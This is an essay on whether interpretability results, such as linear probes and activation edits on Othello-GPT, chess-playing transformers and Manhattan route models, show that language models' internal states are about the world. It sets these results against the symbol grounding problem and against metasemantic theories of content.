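# Interpretability findings as evidence that language models' states and words are about the world

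## The dispute over meaning and the ways of looking inside a model

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. It produces whole sentences by adding one of the likelier pieces to the input and repeating the computation. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on example conversations and on answers that people have ranked. Leading models now match or exceed people on tests of graduate-level science, as Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models*.

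Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a language model's output is about the world. When a model produces the sentence "Paris lies north of Marseille", people read it as a claim about two cities. Sceptics hold that readers supply the whole connection between the sentence and the cities, and that the network handles only patterns of words. Some of their opponents cite results from interpretability research, which studies the numbers a network computes between input and output. Researchers have used those numbers to recover the positions of pieces on a game board, the coordinates of places and the dates of events, and have found a line that separates true statements from false ones. Drawing a conclusion about meaning from these results requires a philosophical premise as well as an experimental one.

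### The grounding problem and the octopus

The sceptical worry is older than language models. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the interpretation of a symbol system could be intrinsic to the system, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, in which a reader who knows no Chinese can look up any word and find only more Chinese. He proposed tying the names of categories to the sensory representations a system uses to sort things, so that its symbols are based on contact with what they name. A network that learns from text alone has no such sensory representations to build on.

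Bender and Koller (2020) applied this worry to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, which they identify with the speaker's communicative intent. They argue that a system that learns only from form does not get enough information to learn that relation.

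In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. O handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's suggestions, O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it repeats something B often wrote in similar exchanges, "Cool idea, great job!" A assumes a person is replying and may well accept the answer. Then a bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O fails because a useful answer depends on which things in the world the words refer to.

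Part of the argument is a prediction that O's behaviour will eventually reveal its lack of understanding, and that prediction looks weaker now. Bender and Koller typed the bear message into GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got back "You're not going to get away with this!" It would be surprising to get that reply from a leading model today. A defender can reply that today's chatbots have been fine-tuned, whereas the argument concerns systems that learn only from predicting strings.

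The deeper claim is that text alone contains too little signal to teach a system which words go with which things. Fluent behaviour does not directly refute that claim, but interpretability results might. If a network trained only on text develops internal states that correspond to the layout of what the text describes, then text carries more signal about the world than the octopus story suggests. Bender and Koller discuss several earlier studies that looked inside language models, but those studies mostly found grammatical structure, such as subject-verb agreement, which counts as form under Bender and Koller's definitions. More results about grammar would therefore not challenge their position, but results about things outside language do.

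### Content, reference and understanding

Arguments about meaning in language models often conflate three questions. Do the model's internal states have content, so that they are about something and can be correct or mistaken? Do its words refer to particular things or properties? Does it understand what it produces?

Whether a system's words refer to the world, whether its inner states are about the world, and whether it understands are separate questions that can have different answers. A printed railway timetable contains words that refer to Paris, though nothing in the paper tracks Paris or understands anything. An animal's brain may contain states about the location of food even though the animal has no words. Understanding concerns the system as a whole. Bender and Koller define it as recovering a speaker's intent from an expression, and a system could have inner states about cities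 without being able to do that.

The timetable has what philosophers call derived content, meaning that its words are about Paris only because people use and read them that way. Harnad was asking for intrinsic content, which a system's states have in their own right. In *Intro to the Symposium*, which presents a journal's special issue on representation in brains and AI, Sprevak and Fallon report that two contributors, Raphaël Millière and Dimitri Coelho Mollo, ascribe intrinsic content to language models and deny that it requires senses or a body. Whether one agrees depends largely on one's metasemantics, the theory of what gives a state or expression its content.

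Researchers use the word "feature" both for a property of the input, such as a dog's snout in a picture, and for the pattern inside the network that responds to it. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay for interpretability researchers, separates the two using a distinction from the philosophy of mind, in which the inner pattern is the vehicle and what it represents is the content. Experiments on networks locate candidate vehicles, but there is dispute over what, if anything, those vehicles represent.

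### Activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token's list with a weighted mix of information from other tokens, so the list for "it" can gain information about the noun that "it" stands for. After the last layer, the network converts the result into probabilities for the next token.

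An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at a given layer for a given input. Activations change with the input, while the network's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same, so activations are the natural place to look for a trace of what a particular text describes. An activation of a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a direction is a line in that space along which some property appears to vary.

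### Reading a property off the activations

A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts some property of the input from a model's activations alone. Millière and Buckner explain the method by asking whether a model represents the subject of a sentence as singular or plural when it predicts the verb. A researcher labels sentences by the number of their subjects, runs them through the language model without changing its weights, and saves the activation at one layer for each sentence. She then trains the probe to predict the labels from the saved activations. In the simplest case the probe is linear. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and converts the sum into a probability that the subject is plural. Training it amounts to finding a direction with singular subjects towards one end and plural subjects towards the other. If the probe is also accurate on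 sentences it wasn't trained on, that is evidence that the activations carry information about grammatical number.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, makes "carry information" exact by means of an inequality from information theory:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) ≥ H(Z) − L

Z is the label and h is the activation. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label without the activation, H(Z | h) is the uncertainty given the activation, and L is the probe's expected loss, which grows as the probe assigns less probability to the right label. If half the subjects are plural, H(Z) is one bit. If the probe's expected loss is then 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

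Because a probe is itself trained, a powerful enough one can learn a task from almost any input that preserves the words, and its score then reflects its own training more than the language model's. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, checked for this using ELMo, an early language model, and part-of-speech tagging, which gives each word in a sentence one of 45 labels such as noun or verb. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task its selectivity.

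A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A larger probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger one could learn random tags almost as well. Hewitt and Liang also ran the linear probe on a version of the network whose context-combining layers had not been trained. It still tagged 96.3% of words correctly, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. The clear difference was in selectivity, which was 20.6 for the untrained layers and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer.

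*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for being unlike language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task must always give it the same label, so the best solution is pure memorisation. This is a stronger objection to using selectivity to measure linguistic knowledge than to using it to detect probes that can memorise.

Researchers still use such controls, and now design them to test for the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes on LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B that predict whether a state from a model's written-out reasoning will work when researchers patch it in. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the true labels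 among states at the same position. The real probes score higher than this control by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

A selective probe has passed a test against one kind of shortcut, but it may still be relying on some other property that correlates with the labelled one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to indicate that a representation "genuinely encodes" the labelled property.

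### Changing the activations

Even a perfect probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right apparatus might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word, because the pond does not use the ripples. To test whether a system uses information, a researcher has to intervene on it. Millière and Buckner adopt an account of causation on which X directly causes Y if some possible manipulation of X would change Y, or its probability, while every other variable stays fixed.

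To test whether a model uses grammatical number, a researcher gives it a beginning such as "The man with the children" and notes the probabilities it assigns to the next word. She then runs it again, but alters the activation at the chosen layer so that probes can no longer tell singular from plural, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the model used the information, it should get worse at choosing the verb form. Harding insists that it must get worse in the expected way, and gives an example that she credits to a referee. Suppose the model first puts 99% on "is" and 1% on "are". A shift to 50% each is evidence that it was using number, but a shift to 99% "was" and 1% "were" is not, even if the output is now worse, because the verb is still singular. A stronger test pushes the activation from singular towards plural and checks whether "are" becomes more likely than "is".

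The method's main weakness is that one activation carries information about many properties at once. An edit aimed at grammatical number could also disrupt the model's information about which word depends on which, and that disruption would cause the verb error. Harding's safeguard is to train probes for the other properties too and require that the edit barely change their predictions. Researchers can also compare the edit with a random one of similar size. Neither precaution covers a property that nobody thought to probe for. The evidence for number is still good. Millière and Buckner cite 2022 work by Lasri and colleagues in which erasing number information from a model's activations directly impaired its subject–verb agreement.

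### The argument and its missing premise

These methods fit philosophical theories of representational content. Millière and Buckner say in their 2026 survey that such theories, especially naturalistic ones, have converged on two main conditions. The information condition requires an internal state to reliably carry information about what it is supposed to represent. The use condition requires that information to help guide the system's later processing and behaviour. Shea, a philosopher whose account Harding draws on, adds that carrying and using the information must serve some task or function.

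Harding turned such conditions into tests on language models. A successful probe shows that a state carries information, and a well-controlled intervention shows that the model uses it. Her further criterion, that the state could in principle misrepresent, is more contentious. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects it, along with her practice of defining representation relative to a particular task.

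With the tests in hand, the usual argument from an interpretability finding to a claim about content runs like this, where X is whatever the researchers decoded:

1. A probe recovers X from a model's activations on held-out inputs, and controls make it unlikely that the probe did the work by itself. So the activations carry information about X.
2. Interventions on those activations change the output in the way that a change in X would call for. So the model uses the information.
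3. A state that carries information about X, and whose information about X the system uses, is thereby about X.
4. So some of the model's internal states are about X.

Experiments support premises 1 and 2, and better experiments can strengthen that support. Premise 3, which people tend to leave out, is a metasemantic claim, and more accurate probes will not establish it.

Millière and Buckner say that passing both tests does not yet show that a state can be correct or incorrect about anything, since a mere link in a causal chain could pass them too. They look for that in a history of selection, such as training, that gives the state a function. Sprevak and Fallon describe a similar doubt in neuroscience, raised in an article by John Krakauer and William Ramsey, who argue that talk of "causal mediators" explains and predicts as much as talk of neural representations does. In the grammar example,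 that would mean saying only that a certain pattern of activation lies between the noun and the verb and affects the verb.

Premise 3 also leaves it unclear which X a state is about. This hardly matters for grammatical number, which is a property of the text the model receives. Harding's properties are mostly of that kind, and she stipulates the model's task to avoid the grounding problem. It matters more when X is the latitude of Paris. A text-trained model's activations can carry information about where Paris is only through what people have written about it, and as long as the writing is accurate, the actual location and the written one match. Any probe that recovers one therefore recovers the other, and any intervention that shows the model using one will also appear to show it using the other. Read literally, premise 3 makes the state about both, so a sceptic can accept every experimental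 result and still hold that the state is about the text. Ruyant defends a related view of whole models in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, arguing that they directly represent a class, constructed by their makers, of appropriate linguistic productions, rather than the world.

The conclusion in line 4, if it stands, is only about internal states. Concluding that the model's word "Paris" refers to Paris requires either a further premise connecting the word to the state or an account of reference that does not depend on internal states, such as the view that a name refers to something because of its history among the people who have used it.

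## Board positions inside transformers trained on game moves

Researchers can more easily tell whether a model's state is about the text or about the world when the subject is a board game than when it is a city, because they can control the text about the game but not everything that people have written about Paris. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer only on lists of moves from the game Othello, then searched its activations for the position on the board. A list of moves never states the position, but anyone who knows the rules can calculate it. The researchers could therefore check every square that a probe decoded and work out which moves a different position would allow.

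### Training Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour several times during a game, but the game record lists only the squares played, such as "C5, C6, D6", without their colours.

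The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers, and each of its activations is a list of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Li and colleagues started it from random weights and gave it no rules, no picture of the board and no indication that C4 lies next to B4. They trained it only to predict the next move from the moves so far.

They trained separate copies on two collections of games. One contained about 140,000 championship games between human players, 80% of which they used for training. For the other, they sampled games at random from the tree of all legal games, 20 million for training and almost 3.8 million for validation. These synthetic games follow the rules but show no strategy. The researchers then checked, at each move of the held-out games, whether the network's top-ranked next move was legal. That move was illegal 0.01%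 of the time for the copy trained on synthetic games, 5.17% for the copy trained on championship games, and 93.29% for an untrained network with random weights.

A network might score this well by memorising games. To test this, Li and colleagues made another set of 20 million training games that left out every game opening with C5, one of black's four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. On the withheld games, a copy trained on this set still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time. Li and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that different orders of moves can lead to the same position, so some of the test positions may have come up in training games that opened differently. The test therefore rules out memorisation of whole sequences, but it doesn't show how many of the positions were new.

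### Decoding the board

Li and colleagues next trained probes to label each square black, white or empty from the network's activation after a given move. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Linear probes did badly. On the copy trained on synthetic games, their error rate never fell below 20.4%, compared with 26.7% at best on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7% at the seventh layer, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of an untrained network. On the copy trained on championship games, these probes' best error rate was 9.4%.

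Hewitt and Liang's control tasks gave a reason to distrust larger probes, which can learn a task by themselves. The comparison with an untrained network reduces much of that worry here. An untrained network also passes on some information about the moves, so a probe that could work out the board from the moves by itself should have done better on that network than the actual probes did. The failure of the linear probes was still puzzling, because each layer of a transformer starts by taking weighted sums of its inputs, and a property that no weighted sum can recover would be hard for the next layer to use.

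*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that a linear probe can recover the board from the network Li and colleagues had trained on synthetic Othello games if the labels are relative to the player about to move. The probe classified each square as empty, "mine" (a disc of the player about to move) or "yours" (a disc of the opponent), and was correct for 99.6% of squares at its best layer. With the labels black, white and empty, a linear probe reached at most 75.0%, while a nonlinear probe reached 98.7%.

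Algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc belongs to the player about to move exactly when c and t match, so the "mine or yours" value is m = c × t. If the activations contain m along some direction, then the colour is c = m × t, and a linear probe can't compute that product because it only adds weighted inputs. Any weight on m improves its colour predictions on black's turns and worsens them equally on white's, so the probe can only tell occupied squares from empty ones. A probe that identified every empty square and assigned colours to the others at random would be right about 0.53 + 0.47/2, or 76%, of the time, which is roughly where the linear probes' accuracy levelled off.

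Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions". Someone watching a game would naturally label the discs black and white, but "mine" and "yours" are simpler for a network that has to predict both players' moves, because the same rule then covers every turn. This result also complicates the argument from findings to content. Given whose turn it is, "black" and "mine" carry the same information, and researchers have successfully edited the network's states using either set of labels. Premises 1 and 2 of the argument are therefore about equally secure for both descriptions, and they do not settle whether the state is about a black disc or about a disc belonging to the player to move.

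### One square, from probe to intervention

The position after one move can be worked out by hand. Rows run from A at the top to H, and columns from 1 to 8. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and white with discs on D5 and E4. If black opens with C5, it traps the white disc on D5 and turns it black. White then has one disc left, on E4, and three legal replies: C4, C6 and E6.

The linear probe for D5 has three directions, one each for "mine", "yours" and "empty". It multiplies each direction with the activation x, number by number, and adds up the results to get three scores. It then converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. If the scores were 0 for "mine", 4 for "yours" and 0 for "empty", the probe would give "yours" a probability of about 96%, which is correct because white is about to move and the disc on D5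 is black.

To flip the square, Nanda and colleagues add the "mine" direction to the activation:

x′ = x + α p

Here p is the probe's "mine" direction for D5, and α sets the size of the push. The push raises the score for "mine" by α times the squared length of p. If that score rises to 6 and the other two don't change, the probe gives "mine" a probability of about 88%. This change in the probe's answer is trivial, since the probe supplied the direction. The important question is how the rest of the network responds to the altered activation.

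If D5 held a white disc, white would have five legal moves: B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. C6 would no longer be legal, because it depended on trapping a black disc on D5. The researchers compare the legal moves on the edited board with the same number of the network's top-ranked moves. Each illegal move in that top-ranked group counts as one error, as does each legal move missing from it. A network that ignored the edit would still rank C6 in its top five and make between two and six errors.

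No legal game reaches the edited position, because after one move black must have four discs and white one. Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edits that led to positions reachable by legal play and 1,000 that led to unreachable ones like this. They changed the activation step by step, rather than with a single addition, and chose each step to reduce the gap between the probe's output and the edited board as much as possible. Without intervention, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the edited board for the reachable positions and 2.59 for the unreachable ones. After intervention, the averages were 0.12 and 0.06.

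In both studies the edit had to cover several layers. When Li and colleagues changed a square at one layer, the next layer sometimes partly restored the original disc, because later computation also uses earlier information that the edit did not change. They got their best results by editing five layers in a row. Nanda and colleagues added their single direction at each layer and averaged 0.10 errors for flipped squares, compared with 2.72 without intervention. For squares that they edited to be empty, they averaged 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73. Their simpler method is better evidence, because a step-by-step search for an activation with the desired effect could find one unlike anything the network normally produces, and adding one fixed direction is much less likely to do so.

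*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a case where probe accuracy did not predict the effect of intervention. In its experiments on smaller versions of Othello-GPT, linear probes on the first layer's activations were about equally accurate for networks with one, four and eight layers. Editing the decoded board worked about as well in a four-layer network as in the full-sized one, but it did not change the one-layer network's predictions the way a real change of position would.

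The network does not always seem to work out the full board before predicting legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which all 64 squares were decoded correctly with the earliest at which the predicted moves were all correct. From about the thirtieth move onwards, the moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board, and increasingly so as the game went on. Late in a game few squares are empty and many of those are legal, so the network may be able to predict moves without the full board. Yet editing the board representation still worked at that stage, with 0.11 errors on average against 1.99 without intervention. They conclude that the network probably contains several mechanisms for predicting legal moves. Whether the decoded squares amount to one coherent model of the game is disputed.

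### Chess, and a property of the players

The best Othello results came from networks trained on artificial games, in larger quantities than few real subjects could supply, and attempts to edit a network trained on human Othello games had gone poorly. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the set of human games was too small. He trained transformers on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess. The networks read each game as a string of characters and predicted the next character, so they also had to learn where each move began and ended. The larger one, with 16 layers and 50 million weights, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It wasn't repeating games from its training data, since all 100 of its games in a sample had departed from the training set by the tenth turn.

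Linear probes classified each square as empty or as one of the six kinds of piece in either colour, which makes 13 possible states. As in Othello, the probes worked relative to the player whose turn it was. On held-out games they classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 74.7% for probes on an untrained network.

Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move, such as a white pawn on C2, and subtracted that square's "my pawn" direction from the activations, leaving the game record in the input unchanged. He did this for 5,000 positions and sampled five moves from each. The edit raised the share of moves that would be legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92.0%.

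Part of that gain might come from the edit merely discouraging moves from C2. But the edited network also made more illegal moves on the real board, where its legal rate fell from 99.9% to 85.4%. Karvonen attributes the drop to moves onto squares that the edit had emptied, such as a queen landing on C2 while the pawn was still there. One would expect such moves if the edit had removed the pawn from the network's record of the position, but not if it had only discouraged pawn moves. The edit also made the probes decode the other pawns less distinctly.

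Karvonen also found that the networks represent the players' skill, which is not part of the board position. The networks were given only the moves. Using the ratings listed with the games, he trained a probe to tell games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. He then took the difference between the average activations for strong and weak players and added it to the network's activations during play. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the larger network's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. Subtracting the difference lowered the rate to 5.9%.

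A decoded rating looks closer to content about the world than a decoded pawn does, because a rating belongs to a person and the person does not appear in the record. A sceptic could reply that the state may be about how good the moves have been so far, which is a property of the record. Since good players tend to make good moves, neither the probe nor the intervention distinguishes the two readings.

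### Seven models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested whether the result depends on one small architecture. They trained seven language models on the two Othello collections, from GPT-2 up to versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with seven billion weights. After training on all the synthetic games, every model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. Error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to predict two moves in a row. Prior training on ordinary language often made a model slightly worse at the game.

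They compared the models with one another instead of training probes on each square. They took two models' activations for the same games, F₁ and F₂, and looked for a single linear transformation W that made the difference between WF₁ and F₂ as small as possible. They then measured the similarity of the aligned activations on a scale where 100% means they point in exactly the same direction. Scores for different pairs of models ranged from 69.2% to 97.2%. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure of up to 99% and describes the result as grounding without supervision.

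Yuan and Søgaard seem to overstate this result when they call it considerably stronger evidence than the earlier work and a counterexample to Harnad's and Bender and Koller's doubts. Two models can have similar activations because both track the position, or because both track something simpler, such as how far the game has gone. The comparison also used models trained on only 20,000 games. On synthetic games, those models still chose illegal moves between 27% and 38% of the time, so a high similarity score between two of them is not a match between two models that have mastered the game. The study's error rates are a firmer contribution, because they show that learning to play legally from move lists doesn't depend on one architecture. The interventions remain the main evidence that a network uses an internal board.

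### The look-up table and the levels of understanding

Philosophers have used Othello-GPT mostly to argue against the view that language models work like look-up tables, which Cameron Yetman calls the look-up table view in *Representation in large language models*. A look-up table stores inputs next to their outputs and answers by finding the right entry, so a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12. If Othello-GPT were such a table, the copy trained without games opening with C5 should have failed on them, but it did not.

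Yetman says that this copy had never seen a large number of possible board configurations, which is a stronger claim than Li and colleagues' footnote supports. The argument that the network does more than look things up still holds. A table of move sequences would lack the withheld sequences. A table of positions would be useful only if the network first worked out the position from its input, which is a list of moves, and that already goes beyond looking things up.

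Defenders of the lookup-table explanation can say that the table is approximate. Such a table sorts inputs into groups by shared features and gives an unfamiliar input the answer for the most similar group. A translation system that grouped words by pairs of letters could handle "kitty" without having seen it, because it shares letter pairs with "kitten". Yetman replies that the groups would themselves be representations of features of the input. But pairs of letters are features of text, so this reply does little to show that a network represents the world. The interventions are a better answer. They leave the list of moves unchanged, so a table that compared lists of moves would give the same predictions as before, but the network's predictions change to fit the edited board.

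For Yetman, successful behaviour alone does not show representation, since a driver without a map might reach a school only because she happens to take every right turn. On this account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system uses that information, and using it enables reliable behaviour concerning the feature. Nanda and colleagues' probes and interventions provide the evidence that Othello-GPT meets these conditions. Yetman stays neutral on whether such states are about text or about the wider world.

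For Othello, it hardly matters whether we call the decoded position a complicated property of the move list or the state of the game. The rules and the moves together fix the position completely, and the 20 million synthetic games had no physical board behind them, so the two descriptions are equivalent. The experiment is therefore a clean test of whether training on sequences can produce a state that tracks something the sequences never spell out. But it is a poor test of whether such states can refer to anything beyond the sequences, such as the latitude of Paris, which does not follow from any list of words plus the rules of a game.

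*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) fits findings like these into an account of understanding as grasping how things are connected. At the lowest of its three levels, conceptual understanding, a model has a feature that links many descriptions of one thing, such as the various ways of mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. State-of-the-world understanding adds contingent connections between features, such as between Michael Jordan and being a basketball player, and keeps track as the facts change. Principled understanding requires a compact mechanism that unifies many facts, rather than a store of memorised ones. Othello-GPT fits the middle level best, because whether D5 holds a black disc can change from one move to the next, and the decoded board changes with it.

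They also consider the objection that any network that learns to predict the output of a complicated process will develop internal variables that correlate with it, and that correlation alone does not make those variables about anything. Like Millière and Buckner, they reply that such states also have a causal role and a function acquired in training. The Othello interventions provide evidence only about the causal role.

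Beckmann and Queloz caution that sophisticated mechanisms coexist with memorised fragments and shallow rules of thumb, which affects how far people can trust a model. The late-game shortcuts in Othello-GPT are a small example. They recommend asking which mechanism handles a given task in a given model, rather than where language models as a class belong in the hierarchy. On this approach, Othello-GPT supports only limited inferences about a chatbot. It was trained only to predict legal moves, and tracking the board helps with every prediction. A general language model has to predict a vast range of text, and tracking the state of any one subject helps with only a small part of it.

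## Whether a decoded board amounts to a model of the game

The edits to Othello-GPT's activations are good evidence that the network uses a record of the position. Li and colleagues called that record an emergent world model. People use the phrase for anything from a record of where the discs are to an understanding of the rules of the game. A network could have such a record without understanding the rules, so it matters which of the two the argument about content needs.

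### Criteria for a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer criteria that researchers can test. All three had worked on the original Othello study. They begin with a world and an observation function, α, which turns a state of the world into the network's input. The lower part of the network, f, turns that input into activations. A world model, M, is a simplified version of the world that one can reach by two routes: a function φ leads to it from the world itself, and a function g leads to it from the activations. The activations contain the model if, for every state w of the world,

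φ(w) = g(f(α(w)))

In Othello, w is a game in progress, α writes down its moves, and M lists each of the 64 squares as mine, yours or empty. The left side of the equation reads the position directly from the board. The right side feeds the moves to the network and applies a probe to its activations. If the two sides agree, or in practice nearly always agree, the activations contain a model of the position. Both φ and g have to be simple, and g is usually a linear probe. Otherwise, a powerful enough g could compute the board by itself, or a researcher could define M as whatever the activations contain.

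Further conditions exclude cases where finding M would be unsurprising. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can read M straight off the input. The Othello board meets this condition because a weighted sum gives each move a fixed effect on each square, while the effect a move actually has on D5 depends on the discs around it. A world model is "emergent" only if no simple function can read M off the output. The board meets this condition too, because when one square is left empty, the list of legal moves contains at most that square, which isn't enough to work out the colours of the 63 discs.

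A "causal" world model also affects the output, and the interventions on Othello-GPT showed that its board model does. A world model is causally complete if it determines the output by itself. Othello-GPT's probably isn't, since late in a game the correct moves often appear at an earlier layer than the correct board.

The requirement that a model be learned is harder to meet in language. Counts of how often words occur near one another contain a rough linear model of some facts, such as which capital belongs to which country. A linear probe that recovers those facts from a network may therefore have found something already available in the input.

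Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately use a weak definition of a world model. It covers the current state of the world but not the effects of actions. It also depends on a network's internals rather than its performance, so a program that predicted every tic-tac-toe position from a stored table of move sequences would have no world model. By this standard, Othello-GPT has a model of the position, but that doesn't establish that it has a model of the game, meaning the rules that lead from one position to the next.

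### A board assembled from local rules

In mid-2024 students in a training programme set up by Neel Nanda examined how Othello-GPT gets from a list of moves to a board. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes their work in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. They found single neurons that behave like narrow rules. One marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours" if a player has just taken A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. A move at A4, on the top edge, captures downwards only if an unbroken run of the opponent's discs ends at one of the player's own. The neuron's rule ignores colour, so it must be wrong in some games. Another neuron marks B4 as empty if B4 does not come before A4 in the list of moves.

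Some of these rules contradict one another, but adding up large numbers of them almost always gives the right board. The students conjecture that the network has no short, general procedure for working out who owns a square, only a "bag of heuristics".

Mitchell had doubted the original Othello result, but the success of linear probes impressed her, and she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove it. Her remaining objection is that a world model should also be abstract and easy to use. She likens Othello-GPT to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions by adding more and more circles, and contrasts it with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. She doubts that Othello-GPT's rules could adapt to a ten-by-ten board. She also notes that, to her knowledge, the students' report had not been peer reviewed.

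How much this weakens the case for a world model depends on which kind of world model is meant. Beckmann and Queloz describe a crow outside a window that can hear two people's Othello moves but cannot see their board. After many games, the crow starts to call out moves itself, and someone finds a grid of two kinds of seeds that exactly matches the current position. If the crow updated its seeds through thousands of small habits and had never worked out the rule for capturing discs, the seeds would still show the position, and the crow would still rely on them.

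The same holds for the formal definition, which requires φ and g to be simple but not f, the network's own computation. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg mention Othello-GPT's brittle heuristics and treat a network of this kind as having a world model that explains only part of its behaviour. The heuristics study therefore barely affects the first two premises of the argument about content. It counts against the stronger claim that Othello-GPT has grasped the game, in the sense of having one compact mechanism that covers every case. It also gives some reason to expect mistakes in unusual positions.

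### Different routes to the same state

One can look for such mistakes without examining the network's internal states. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how little can be proved by the usual test, which checks whether the network's next move is legal. If Connect Four's seven columns were each 1,000 discs high and play continued until the grid was full, a program that chose columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns would rarely be full.

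Their alternative treats a domain as a finite automaton, a set of states plus rules that fix where each move leads. Sequences that lead to the same state must allow exactly the same continuations. If the automaton has no redundant states, sequences that lead to different states must differ in at least one continuation, though the difference may appear only many moves later. This gives two tests. The compression test takes two sequences that end in the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two sequences that end in different states and checks whether the network identifies the continuations that are legal after one and illegal after the other.

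Compression requires a network to treat different move sequences alike when they lead to the same position. For example, the Othello openings C5-C6-D6 and D6-C6-C5 produce the same board, and in both cases white has two legal replies, C4 and E6. A network that keeps track of the board should allow only those two replies after either opening.

The most extensive results are about driving directions in Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of real taxi rides, generated routes between them on a map of 4,580 intersections, and wrote each route as a list of turns. They trained separate transformers on shortest routes, on shortest routes through a map with randomly altered street lengths, and on random walks. All scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

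| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A linear probe could recover the taxi's location more than 90% of the time in networks that mostly failed to treat two routes to the same corner as equivalent. This is a reason for caution about premise 1 taken alone, because activations can carry information about a location that the network does not use consistently. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the routes that the random-walk network produced, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. A map reconstructed from correct routes corrupted at the same error rate was much closer to the real one, so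 occasional errors don't explain the false streets.

The faults showed up in driving too. The network trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 99% of the time. When each of its turns had a 1% chance of being swapped for a random legal one, the figure fell to 69%, and at 10% to 8%. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half the turns were swapped.

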